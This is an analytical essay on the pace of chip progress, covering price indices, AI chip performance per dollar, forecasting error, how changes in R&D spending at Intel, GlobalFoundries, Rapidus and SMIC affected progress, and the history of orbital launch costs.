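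Costs also came to depend more on the buyer. The set of masks for a chip design cost at most $700,000 at the 130 nm node and at least $10 million at 14 nm. Intel could spread this cost over hundreds of millions of processors, but many designers that used foundries could not, and several complained that their transistors were no longer getting cheaper. Nvidia and AMD skipped a node and made graphics chips on the 28 nm process for five years, until 2016.

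### Did the official index exaggerate the slowdown?

The economists Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argued in 2015 that the sharp slowdown in the fall of processor prices was mostly an illusion. Official statisticians seem to have relied on Intel's list prices. Until the mid-2000s, Intel cut a processor's list price as it aged. After that it changed list prices much less often, and the economists suspected that it was giving some customers private discounts instead. If so, an index based on list prices would show almost no fall in the price of an ageing chip, even though buyers were paying less.

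They therefore used only newly released processors, whose list prices they believed to be close to what buyers paid. By this measure, quality-adjusted prices fell by about 40% a year in both 2000–2008 and 2008–2012.

Flamm objected that large customers had received heavy discounts even on new chips before 2006, as evidence from an antitrust case showed. He also pointed out that Intel was still changing its list prices in 2008 and 2009, when some price lists changed the prices of 35–40% of existing desktop processors. His third objection was that the finding of a steady decline depended on measuring quality by a single speed test instead of a fuller set of chip features.

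Flamm then checked shop prices for signs of hidden discounts, using 1,580 monthly observations of 163 Intel processors sold online between 2000 and 2010. If Intel had started to discount its older chips privately, their shop prices should have fallen further below the list price after 2006. He found no such change. He suggested that Intel's prices had really stopped falling, partly because of weaker competition from AMD and a campaign to raise profit margins that began in about 2010.

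This test is useful but limited. Only about a fifth of Intel's processors were sold boxed, mainly to small computer makers and shops, while the private discounts would have gone to large computer makers. The data also end just as the period when prices changed most slowly begins.

The speed tests are a rough check on both sides. Between 2005 and 2016, performance rose by 17–25% a year. If new processors had cost the same as the ones they replaced, the price of a unit of performance would have fallen by 15–20% a year. A 40% fall at constant prices would require performance to grow by 67% a year, which is faster than in the late 1990s. The tests leave out the benefit of extra cores, so the true fall may have been somewhat larger than 20%, unless higher prices cancelled the difference. The official figure of 3% probably exaggerates the technical slowdown, but the slowdown was still large.

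### The current rate for AI chips

AI chips have improved much faster than that. Their performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated in November. Epoch AI calculated this from estimated sales and prices of 24 kinds of chip, adjusted for inflation and weighted by how much buyers spent on each.

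The growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The interval is wide because the data cover only 12 quarters and one big change of generation. But a longer comparison also gives 49% a year, since Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in volume in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016.

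Other estimates are a little lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses an earlier finding that the cost of a fixed amount of hardware performance fell by 30% a year, which means performance per dollar rose by 43% a year. The chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses Epoch AI's data, so it is not an independent check.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, examined 102 Nvidia chips released between 2007 and 2025. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI computing. The results depend heavily on what the buyer needs:

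| What a dollar buys | Yearly growth, 2007–2025 |
|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 41% |
| 32-bit operations per second | 31% |
| Memory capacity | 9% |
| Memory bandwidth (how fast data moves to and from memory) | 8% |

These figures use launch prices without an adjustment for inflation, so the real growth was somewhat faster.

Chips can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but halving the length usually doubles the number of operations per second. AI programs can often tolerate the loss of precision, so their users benefit from the extra speed, but 4 bits can be halved only twice more. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations by their length in bits, so halving the length and doubling the operations leaves the result unchanged. Del Sozzo and colleagues measure progress in one format at a time. They warn that "Huang's law", a popular claim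 about Nvidia's progress, mixes formats, which nearly doubles the apparent rate.

Their 16-bit figure still includes one change of format, because Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016 and the researchers used 32-bit speeds for earlier years. If the switch doubled the measured speed, it accounts for about 5 percentage points of the 41%.

**Specialisation.** In 2017 Nvidia added circuits called Tensor Cores, which do the matrix multiplication that AI depends on. Together with 16-bit hardware, they raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. Scientists who need 64-bit precision have done worse, because the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips has fallen since 2022.

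Performance per dollar depends partly on the seller's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that the price of Nvidia's H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which raised its performance per dollar by 15% with no technical change. Margins also distort comparisons between companies. Google's TPU v6e appears to give about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI bases the TPU's cost on what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the GB300's on what customers pay Nvidia. Nvidia's gross margin is 75%, so the GB300 would come out ahead if Epoch AI counted its direct cost instead.

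An AI chip's price includes its memory. If memory makes up 30% of the cost and becomes 50% more expensive, the chip costs 15% more to make even if the processor hasn't changed. Memory can also limit how much of the processor's speed a program can use. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that compares hardware for running AI models by memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second.

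Measuring performance per watt avoids the problem of prices. For the fastest Nvidia chip of each year, 16-bit performance per watt grew by 55% a year, while memory bandwidth per watt grew by 19%. So most of the gain in computing speed is technical, although Tensor Cores and the change in number format contributed to it.

A chart that follows ordinary processors until about 2010 and AI chips afterwards would look fairly steady, because it switches to the faster product when the older one slows down. Buyers can make the same switch if their software runs well on a GPU. But someone who forecast computing costs in 2005 would have had to guess that such a product was coming.

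Electronics often advances in jumps like the arrival of Blackwell. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used about 1.74 million records from two distributors' catalogues to track 29 measures of component quality. They looked for runs of years in which the best products improved by at least 26% each year, and 78% of these runs lasted only one year. In three-year periods that began with one of these jumps, the first year brought 79% of the total gain on average. Starting each period with a jump inflates the first year's share, but the gains that followed were still usually small by comparison.

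### Chips compared with other technologies

To judge whether chips are unusually steady, we need a measure that works for any technology. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, provide one, based on the costs of 53 technologies. In their model:

**log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock**

The drift is the average yearly change, and the shocks are random deviations from it. For transistors the drift is −0.50, so cost falls by about 39% in a typical year. The shocks have a standard deviation of 0.24, and a bad shock of that size leaves the cost 27% higher than expected.

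The model also gives the likely error of a forecast. Suppose we have 30 yearly changes to learn from and want to forecast ten years ahead:

1. Ten independent shocks add up to an error of √10, or 3.2, times the typical yearly shock.
2. We know the drift only from past data. Allowing for this raises the error to √(10 + 10²/30), or 3.7 times the yearly shock.
3. Shocks tend to come in runs, with one bad year following another. With the amount of clustering that best matched Farmer and Lafond's data, the error is 4.9 times the yearly shock.

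The next table applies this to eight of their technologies, using the same length of record for each so that the results depend only on how steady each technology's progress is. About two thirds of outcomes should fall within the typical error. The last column converts that error into years of normal progress, which is only a rough measure for technologies with very small drifts.

| Technology | Drift | Typical yearly shock | Expected fall in cost over ten years | Typical error after ten years | Error in years of progress |
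|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 148-fold | factor of 3.2 | 2.4 |
| DRAM | −0.45 | 0.38 | 90-fold | factor of 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 0.32 | 330-fold | factor of 4.8 | 2.7 |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 4,400-fold | factor of 59 | 4.8 |
| Solar panels | −0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7-fold | factor of 2.1 | 7 |
| Low-density polyethylene | −0.10 | 0.06 | 2.7-fold | factor of 1.3 | 3 |
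| Aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 1.2-fold | factor of 1.5 | 20 |
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | 0.02 | 1.2-fold | factor of 1.1 | 5 |

In absolute terms, chips are among the least steady technologies. A ten-year forecast for the cost of a transistor could easily be wrong by a factor of three, while a forecast for the price of milk would probably be within about 10%. But relative to how fast they improve, transistors are the steadiest technology in the table. An error of a factor of three is only about two and a half years of transistor progress.

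Technologies that improve faster generally have larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond fitted a line to this relationship, and it predicts a yearly shock of 0.40 for a technology that improves as fast as transistors, well above the actual 0.24. DRAM's 0.38 is about what the line predicts, perhaps because memory is a standard product whose price swings with shortages and gluts. The unusual steadiness of transistors therefore doesn't extend to every kind of chip.

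The model has done well in hindcasting tests like those of Nagy and colleagues. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, using only six years of data for each. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the model predicts. But Farmer and Lafond had started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen, so the comparison covers only technologies that clearly improved. We should also expect at least one of the remaining 53 to look very steady by luck, and Moore's law gets so much attention partly because its line is so straight.

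### What a logarithmic chart hides

Transistor costs are much harder to predict than aluminium costs, but they look far steadier when each is plotted on its own logarithmic chart. At the average rate, the cost of a transistor fell about 100-million-fold over the 38 years in Farmer and Lafond's data, so on a chart of the whole period an error by a factor of 3.2 takes up only about 6% of the height. Aluminium's cost roughly halved in 40 years, so a much smaller error, by a factor of 1.5, takes up half the height of its chart.

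Changes in the growth rate are also hard to see. When Intel's performance growth rose from 28% to 50% a year, its processors were nearly five times as fast after ten years as they would have been at the old rate, but the change shows up as only a modest bend on a chart that runs from 1971 to 2008.

Steadiness therefore needs less explaining than the usual chart suggests. A theory has to account for the fairly regular shrinking of transistors over about 40 years, but also allow for gaps of two, three or four years between nodes and for large swings in performance and price.

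In Farmer and Lafond's model, progress returns to its normal rate after a bad year but never makes up the lost progress. This fits a low λ better than λ = 1, because with λ = 1 the industry would make up half of the lost progress in about ten years without extra spending. The evidence is weak, though. Most of the cost records are too short to distinguish a slow recovery from none, and many of the shocks probably came from trade disputes, shortages or changes in profit margins rather than from interruptions to research.

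## What happened when chip research was skipped, cut or suddenly raised

Trade disputes and gluts affect recorded chip costs as much as research does, so a better test of research's effect is to look at times when research spending broke from its trend. The chip industry as a whole has never skipped a year of research, but it has cut budgets in slumps. Some firms and countries have stopped competing for years, and a few companies have recently raised their spending very fast.

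### The slumps of 2001, 2009 and 2023

From 1990 to 2021, worldwide spending on chip R&D fell in only four years (2001, 2002, 2009 and 2019), according to IC Insights figures in Semiconductor Digest. The table compares the two largest cuts with the 2023 slump.

| | 2001–02 | 2009 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | −32% in 2001 | about −10% | −8% |
| Factory spending | down by more than 10% | −40% | −6% |
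| R&D | −10%, then −1% | −10% | +1% (US only) |

Jewell (2023), in *Semiconductor CapEx down in 2023*, calls the 2001 fall in sales the largest ever. The 2023 sales figure is from the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Sales Decrease 8.2% in 2023* (2024). R&D took 17.5% of sales in both 2008 and 2009, according to Design & Reuse, so sales and R&D must have fallen by about the same percentage in 2009. The factory figures come from IC Insights' *Semiconductor Industry Capex Forecast to Slump in 2019 and 2020* (2019), Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor Industry CapEx Set for Steepest Decline Since 2008* and Gartner's *Forecast Analysis* (2024). The 2023 R&D figure comes from a US government series, FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*.

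The R&D cuts were larger than they look, because research would normally have grown. If R&D spending usually rises by 10% a year, to pay for 7% more effort at 3% higher wages, the industry spent 18% less than its trend in 2001 and 26% less in 2002. With λ = 1, this shortfall set progress back by about five months over the two years. With λ = 0.4 the loss was a little over two months, and with λ = 0.14 it was less than one month. For 2009 alone, the loss ranges from about two months to ten days, depending on λ.

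No delay of that kind stands out in the years that followed. Intel kept to its two-year cycle through both slumps, until its 14 nm node in 2014. Its next node was very late, but Intel had roughly doubled its R&D spending between 2009 and 2014, so the slump probably didn't cause the delay. Processor performance improved more slowly after 2000, but that was mostly because of overheating, and the slowdown began too soon for the research cuts to have caused it.

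This is only weak evidence for the steady-budget view. The predictions for 2001 and 2002 differ by less than five months, and a node's launch date is uncertain by about that much. A company can announce volume production while many of its chips are still faulty.

Chipmakers protected research partly by cutting factory spending instead. Factory spending fell by 40% in 2009 and then rose by 107% in 2010, which left it about a quarter higher than before the slump. IC Insights found that factory spending rose by at least 45% two years after every slump between 1983 and 2010. Research spending was much steadier. In 1985, when the chip market shrank by 17%, US chip manufacturers raised their R&D spending by 20%.

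The slump of 2023 was barely an interruption. IC Insights (2022) had expected factory spending to fall by 19%, over three times the actual fall. SEMI (2024) reported that sales of chipmaking equipment fell by only 1.3%. Assuming pay rose by 3%, research effort in the United States fell by about 2%, and no view implies that so small a fall would have a visible effect.

A longer and less noticed pause may be a better test. US chip manufacturers spent $34.6 billion on R&D in 2014 and $32.9 billion in 2018, according to the FRED series. With pay rising by 3% a year, their research effort fell by about 15%, whereas it would have grown by 30% at its usual pace. If the whole industry had done the same, it would have lost about 11 months of progress over those four years with λ = 1, and about two months with λ = 0.14.

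Steps at the leading edge took longer afterwards. TSMC took about two years to get from 7 nm to 5 nm, two and a half to reach 3 nm and three more to reach 2 nm. But the American pause is hard to blame for this, because TSMC was expanding its own research quickly, by 20% in 2017 according to Design & Reuse's *Top 10 Semiconductor R&D Spenders Increase Outlays 6% in 2017*. The official series may also leave out research that moved to chip designers or abroad.

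### GlobalFoundries leaves the race

Individual firms have changed course much more abruptly. In August 2018 GlobalFoundries, one of only four companies still developing manufacturing technology for leading-edge processors, stopped work on its 7 nm node. AMD, one of its customers, moved production of its most advanced chips to TSMC.

Continuing would have been very expensive for a company of GlobalFoundries' size. In 2017 its chief executive, Sanjay Jha, estimated that a 7 nm factory would cost $10–12 billion and a 5 nm factory $14–18 billion, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on the weak points of the chip industry. The company's sales were about $6 billion a year, so the 7 nm factory alone would have cost nearly two years of revenue.

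GlobalFoundries has never returned to the leading edge. Its finest process is a 12 nm version of a 14 nm technology that it licensed from Samsung, and TSMC had a comparable process in 2015. GlobalFoundries was about three years behind when it stopped leading-edge research and is about 11 years behind now, so the gap has grown by about a year each year.

GlobalFoundries never tried to catch up, so we don't know what it would have cost. CSIS's *Moore's Law and Its Practical Implications*, a briefing from a Washington think tank, calls catching up an "impossible proposition" because a company that misses a generation also loses the profits that would have paid for the next one. TSMC's combined spending on factories and research often exceeds 40–60% of its revenue, according to the study that Conversable Economist summarised, and a firm without leading-edge customers cannot match that.

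This argument is plausible, but it has nothing to do with λ. Even if doubling the research budget had doubled progress, GlobalFoundries still could not have raised the money. A firm's failure to catch up is therefore poor evidence that research has steeply diminishing returns.

GlobalFoundries' exit also didn't visibly delay anyone else, as TSMC began making 5 nm chips in 2020. If the four companies were largely solving the same problems separately, the industry should have lost little when one of them stopped. However, GlobalFoundries wasn't among the ten largest research spenders in 2017, so its exit would have been hard to notice even with λ = 1.

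### Intel fell behind with money to spend

Intel's trouble with its 10 nm node shows that progress can fail without a funding gap. Intel had planned to make 10 nm chips in about 2016, but did not sell them in large numbers until 2019. By then TSMC had been making 7 nm chips for a year, and these are about as dense as Intel's 10 nm chips.

Intel spent far more on R&D than its rivals throughout. In 2014 it spent twice as much as any other chip company, according to IC Insights' *Top Semiconductor R&D Leaders Ranked for 2014* (2015). In 2021 it spent $15.2 billion, while TSMC spent $4.5 billion. Some of Intel's money went to processor design, but nothing suggests that its manufacturing engineers lacked funds.

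The main cause seems to have been a technical gamble. Intel tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into a given area in one step, when the usual target was a doubling. It also tried to do so without EUV machines, and each extra manufacturing step the older machines needed was another chance for a defect.

None of the three explanations for steady progress predicts a failure like this. In the research equation, progress depends smoothly on effort and difficulty, with no allowance for choosing the wrong design. Someone who had only Intel's launch dates might wrongly infer that it had cut its research in about 2013. The same mistake is possible with any firm that falls behind, so a delay alone is weak evidence about research budgets.

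In 2021 Intel announced a plan to get through five nodes in four years and regain the lead with its 18A process. Its R&D spending rose from about $13.6 billion in 2020 to a peak of $17.5 billion in 2022. It was $16.0 billion in 2023, according to DIGITIMES, and fell to $13.8 billion in 2025. In total, Intel spent about $11 billion more than it would have at the 2020 level, or four fifths of a normal year's budget.

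That seems remarkably cheap, because making up a single skipped year over five years should take 2.9 extra annual budgets if λ is 0.4, and one extra budget even if λ is 1. Intel was more than a year behind. Its first chips made with EUV lithography went on sale at the end of 2023, about four years after those of TSMC and Samsung.

But research was only part of the cost. Intel's manufacturing division had operating losses of about $7 billion in 2023 and $13 billion in 2024, and it was still losing $1.9 billion a quarter in late 2026, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*. Some of those losses would have occurred anyway, so the cost of catching up lies somewhere between the extra research spending alone and that spending plus all the losses.

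Intel has also closed only part of the gap. It began making 18A chips in volume in late 2025, at about the same time as TSMC began making 2 nm chips in volume. However, TechInsights estimated in 2025 that 18A fits 238 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 313 million for TSMC's process.

Intel's chief executive said in November 2026 that the yield of its 18A process, the share of chips that work, had reached 70% (Rojas 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). He did not say how Intel measured it. The first outside customer had only just signed up, for an improved version called 18A-P.

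Intel's next attempt, the 14A process, may go better. Intel expects to start making chips in volume on it in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*). Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* reported that Intel's finance chief compared the fall in 14A's defects with that of the 22 nm node, Intel's last great success.

### Rapidus tries to skip several generations

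Japan is attempting a much longer jump. When a group of companies including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank founded Rapidus in 2022, the most advanced logic chips made in Japan were at about 40 nm, a node that TSMC had reached in 2008. Rapidus planned to go straight to 2 nm by 2027, using technology from IBM. By late 2026 the Japanese government had committed about $15 billion, according to 凤凰网's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026), a Chinese report of a Reuters story.

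For comparison, TSMC spent about $37 billion on R&D alone between 2019 and 2025. Rapidus must fund both its factory and its research from a much smaller sum, though it also has private money. Its share capital reached 425 billion yen ($2.7 billion) in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026), and part of that came from a government agency.

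Rapidus moved quickly at first. It has run a pilot line in Hokkaido since April 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had EUV machines running and a working 2 nm prototype, but no customer had committed to buying in volume.

Turning a prototype into a product has proved harder. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, described trouble with the small memory cells that every processor contains. Single transistors can work well in a demonstration, but a block of memory needs millions of nearly identical ones, so it soon exposes any inconsistency in manufacturing.

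In December 2026 Rapidus postponed its high-performance chips for AI data centres to fiscal 2028 or later. It still plans to start making simpler chips between October 2027 and March 2028, according to *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026). The company blamed the delay on customers' growing demands. That may be true, but the reported trouble with memory cells suggests that the manufacturing process isn't ready either.

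Even if Rapidus meets its new date, it will be about two years behind TSMC, though it would still have closed most of a 14-year lag. The cost would be far below what the low-λ formulas suggest for so many skipped years, mostly because Rapidus did not have to do the missing research itself.

### China without the best machines

China's leading foundry, SMIC, has been trying to catch up for much longer. In *Moore's Law Keeps Chip Leaders Ahead of the Pack*, Culpan reported that SMIC announced 28 nm production three years after TSMC and was making small numbers of 7 nm chips by 2022, four years after TSMC. Culpan concluded that China had not gained on the leaders. TSMC spent about seven times as much on R&D as SMIC in 2021.

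TSMC took about seven years to get from 28 nm to 7 nm. SMIC took about eight, with about a seventh of TSMC's research budget, so it advanced at almost nine tenths of TSMC's pace. If a firm's own research were all that mattered, this would imply a λ of about 0.07, and TSMC would be wasting most of its research budget.

A better explanation is that SMIC also benefited from other people's research. TSMC had already shown which approaches worked, and SMIC bought machines from the same suppliers. It also hired experienced engineers, including Liang Mong-song, who had led research at TSMC and then worked for Samsung before becoming SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017.

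Export controls have since made such help harder to get. ASML has never been able to sell an EUV machine to China, and in 2020 the United States stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese phone and equipment maker. US rules began restricting many other tools in October 2022.

Huawei lost access to advanced chip manufacturing technology and had not quite regained the same level five years later. In October 2020, its best phone had a 5 nm chip made by TSMC. Its next comparable phone with an advanced chip of its own came in August 2023 and used SMIC's 7 nm process. In late 2025, TechInsights found that a newer Huawei chip was made with an improved SMIC process, which it classed as 5 nm but described as less dense than TSMC's version.

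This happened even though China's main state chip fund has raised about 690 billion yuan ($95 billion) in three rounds since 2014. IC Insights had predicted that sanctions would make Chinese chip firms cut factory spending by at least 30% in 2023, but in its 2024 forecast Gartner described China as dominating such spending. China could pay for more factories and for research into substitutes, but it could not buy EUV machines, which had taken decades to develop.

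### Why a follower's bill is too small

The four cases have very different results. Each lag in the table is how many years earlier TSMC had begun volume production of something comparable.

| Case | Earlier lag | Latest lag | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | 3 years (2018) | 11 years | None |
| Intel | 4 years (2023) | 0 to 3 years | Between a quarter and all of it |
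| Rapidus, for Japan | 14 years (2022) | No commercial output yet | None yet; six sevenths if it starts on time |
| SMIC | 3 years at 28 nm | At least 5 years | None |

Intel's range is wide because its 18A process came out at about the same time as TSMC's 2 nm process but has a lower transistor density. SMIC has fallen further behind, even though a follower's problems should be easier to solve than a leader's.

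The firms that have progressed quickly could all buy ASML's machines, while SMIC's lag was longest when it could not. Four cases are too few to prove anything, and China has also had trouble with smaller tools, materials and chip-design software. But we should expect this pattern if much of the industry's knowledge is built into its equipment.

If every chipmaker and toolmaker stopped research for a year, they would later have to do all the missing work themselves, because nobody would have better machines to sell them and no rival would have trained engineers for them to hire. The industry's cost would therefore be at least as high as the catch-up costs of Intel and Rapidus, and probably much higher.

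They are also weak evidence about λ. A follower may catch up cheaply because research responds strongly to money, or because it gets most of the research from others. To separate these explanations, we would need a large cut in research that affected leaders and suppliers together. The slumps of 2001 and 2009 were the closest the industry has come to that.

### The boom of the 1990s

Sudden increases in research spending provide the opposite test, and one happened long enough ago to have had its full effect. According to the FRED series, US chip manufacturers' R&D spending grew by only about 3% a year from 1987 to 1993, so research effort probably hardly grew. Spending then tripled, from $5.5 billion in 1993 to $16.5 billion in 2001.

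Progress also sped up, because the move to a two-year cycle made density grow about one and a half times as fast. An earlier paper, *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004), reported that the price of DRAM memory fell by 12% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 64% a year over the next three years. The annual fall in Intel's processor prices rose from 47% to 62%.

If skilled pay rose by 4% a year, research effort slightly more than doubled between 1993 and 2001. A doubling of effort that speeds up progress by half implies a λ of about 0.5, and allowing for rising difficulty would raise that estimate. At face value, this is strong evidence against a λ of 0.14, which would have made progress only about 12% faster.

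There are good reasons to doubt the estimate of λ, however. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, American firms lost 19 percentage points of the world market during the 1980s and had won them back by 1997. Their research therefore grew faster than the world's, which makes the estimate too low. But the faster cycle began in the mid-1990s, only a year or two after the budgets started to rise, which is too soon for most of the new research to have reached factories.

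The causation may have run partly the other way. SEMATECH's roadmap set a faster schedule and demand for personal computers was booming, so firms had a reason to hire more researchers and the money to do it. The shared-schedule view explains the timing better than either view about research budgets. Even so, the industry could not have kept to the faster schedule if the extra researchers had added as little as a λ of 0.14 implies.

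### The surge since 2022

The current surge in R&D spending is largest at Nvidia. Its spending rose by 47% to $12.5 billion in 2024, according to TechSpot, and then to $18.5 billion in the financial year to January 2026. TSMC's rose more slowly, from about $5.8 billion in 2023 to $7.9 billion in 2025. Toolmakers' sales grew from $107.6 billion in 2022 to $135.1 billion in 2025, according to SEMI, so if they kept spending the same share of sales on R&D, that spending rose by about a quarter.

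The next table shows how much faster progress should become under different values of λ. The figures leave out rising difficulty and delays, and assume that skilled pay rises by 3% a year.

| Who raised research | Rise in effort | Faster progress if λ = 1 | If λ = 0.4 | If λ = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2023–25 | 105% | 105% | 33% | 11% |
| TSMC, 2023–25 | 27% | 27% | 10% | 3% |
| Toolmakers, 2022–25 | 15% | 15% | 6% | 2% |
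| 20 largest chip firms, 2023–24 | 14% | 14% | 5% | 2% |

Nvidia's figure is probably too high, because the company pays its engineers partly in shares, which have risen steeply in value, and needs expensive computers for its own research. Some of the engineers it hired also came from other chip companies. Intel cut its R&D spending by $2.7 billion in 2025, which is more than TSMC added in two years.

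The surge was much smaller across the industry as a whole. In the FRED series, US chip manufacturers' R&D spending rose by 11% between 2022 and 2024, but their research effort rose by only about 4% after adjusting for pay. Their fastest recent growth was between 2018 and 2022, when spending rose by 60%.

If progress depends instead on elapsed time, the extra money should change very little. If it depends on production, AI chips should improve faster because Nvidia and TSMC are making so many more of them. If firms are following a shared schedule, new nodes should arrive on the roadmap dates, and the extra research should go toward solving harder problems.

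So far, nobody has measured an acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown no faster per year since 2023 than it did from 2016 to 2025. Nvidia now launches a new generation every year instead of about every two years, which may be an early result of its larger research staff. But more frequent launches need not mean faster progress, since each generation may improve less on the one before.

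TSMC's record is more informative, because its research budget was growing quickly well before 2022. The budget rose 26% in 2020 and 20% in 2021, and more than doubled between 2019 and 2024. Yet the time between its nodes grew from two years to three. The gain from each node also shrank, and TSMC put the rise in overall chip density from 3 nm to 2 nm at only about 15%.

Neither view about research explains TSMC's slowdown on its own. If difficulty had kept rising at its old rate, TSMC should have sped up considerably with λ = 1 and slightly with λ = 0.14. Difficulty must therefore have increased faster than it did before 2014, at least for density. TSMC's engineers were also working on other things, such as reducing power use, so density understates what the research achieved.

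A firmer verdict isn't possible yet because research takes years to reach products. Hundreds of engineers worked for five years on Intel's Pentium 4, which came out in 2000, according to a trade-press report that *Slowing Moore's Law* cites. Chips that went on sale in 2025 mostly reflect decisions that Nvidia and TSMC made before their budgets rose sharply. The research they paid for in 2025 and 2026 should begin to reach high-volume products in about 2028.

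TSMC's next full node, A14, is due in 2028. If the 27% rise in TSMC's research effort had its full effect (λ = 1), a three-year wait between nodes would shrink to about 2.4 years. With λ = 0.14, it would still be 2.9 years. Since 2 nm production began at the end of 2025, A14 would arrive in the spring of 2028 in the first case and near the end of that year in the second. A few months of trouble with defects could easily hide the difference.

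## Slow periods in other technologies and what caused them

Evidence about long gaps in research has to come from outside the chip industry. Orbital launch, fusion, rechargeable batteries and nuclear power have all had decades in which progress was slow or money was short. In each case we need to know whether research spending fell, whether progress slowed as a result, what else could have slowed it, and how fast it recovered when funding rose again.

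### Orbital launch

Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, estimated the cost of sending a kilogram to low Earth orbit from records of 4,405 launches. In 2024 dollars, the average fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to roughly $20,000 in the early 1970s. It then rose slightly and stayed near that level until the early 1990s. By 2025 it had fallen to $3,868. A statistical test for a change in the trend placed the change in 2010, the year SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket first flew.

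Government funding fell at about the time progress stopped. NASA's budget went from nearly 1% of US GDP in 1966 to less than 0.2% by the late 1970s (Gaetani and Whalley 2026, *Old Space, New Space*). However, that budget covered much more than rocket research, and NASA put a large part of its reduced budget into the Space Shuttle, a partly reusable vehicle meant to make launches cheap and frequent.

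The Space Shuttle made launch more expensive. *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018) puts its cost at $61,700 per kilogram, compared with an average of $18,500 for rockets between 1970 and 2000 (both in 2018 dollars). The Saturn V Moon rocket had been cheaper per kilogram than almost everything that followed it. Launch technology therefore didn't stagnate only because research money ran out, since NASA spent heavily on a new design that turned out to be more expensive.

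Hardly anyone with money to spend was trying to make launches cheap. Many rockets were descended from missiles, which engineers had designed for high performance, and governments used their own country's rockets almost regardless of cost. Jones mainly blames a lack of competition. Terzi and Nicoli found that before 1995 launch costs rose within families of related rockets, and the average fell only because customers switched to cheaper families.

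More spending in the 1990s did not lead to a cheaper rocket. NASA spent $912 million on the X-33 and $205 million on the X-34, two experimental reusable vehicles, according to SpaceNews. *Status of the X-33 Reusable Launch Vehicle Program* (1999), from the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, says the X-33 was meant to demonstrate light fuel tanks, advanced engines and cheap operations with a quick turnaround. The GAO's 2001 testimony, *Space Transportation*, attributes the two programmes' failure to unrealistic cost estimates and goals, and to too little money set aside for technical risks.

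SpaceX then developed Falcon 9 for about a third of the predicted cost or less. It spent around $300 million on Falcon 9 and $90 million on the smaller Falcon 1, and NASA verified both figures. NASA's own cost model had predicted between $1.7 billion and $4.0 billion for Falcon 9, according to Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*. Jones cites a narrower gap, $1.38 billion against $443 million, which is still threefold.

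Falcon 9's advertised price worked out at $2,700 per kilogram launched, about a seventh of the 1970–2000 average. SpaceX kept costs down by making most parts itself, employing fewer people and using nine identical engines on each rocket. NASA also paid it a fixed price for reaching agreed milestones, whereas older NASA contracts covered whatever the contractor spent. Reuse didn't contribute at first, since SpaceX only began recovering boosters in 2015 and Jones still found no saving from it in 2018.

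### What Falcon 9 implies about catching up

This looks like a serious problem for the steady-budget view, which holds that lost years are very expensive to make up. A rough calculation shows how serious:

1. Between 1960 and 1972, launch costs fell by about 12% a year. At that pace, a sevenfold fall takes about 16 years.
2. SpaceX was founded in 2002 and first flew Falcon 9 in 2010, so it made 16 years' worth of progress in eight. That is twice the pace of the 1960s.
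3. With λ = 0.4, working at twice the pace takes 5.7 times the yearly budget. Over eight years, that comes to about 45 of the annual budgets of the 1960s.
4. With λ = 1, it still takes 16 of them.

SpaceX spent less than NASA, which spent more than $1 billion on the Saturn V alone in 1966, before adjusting for inflation. No plausible value of λ fits this, so the research equation must leave out something important about this case.

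SpaceX did not have to discover most of what it used. Jones cites a 1996 study suggesting that engineers could cut the Saturn V's cost by a factor of five, to about the level of SpaceX's later Falcon Heavy. Falcon Heavy costs $1,400 per kilogram, so the Saturn V must have cost roughly $7,000. Falcon 9 cost a seventh as much as the average rocket of the previous decades, but more than a third as much as the Saturn V, the best American rocket of 1967. Much of Falcon 9's apparent progress therefore recovered savings that NASA had already achieved.

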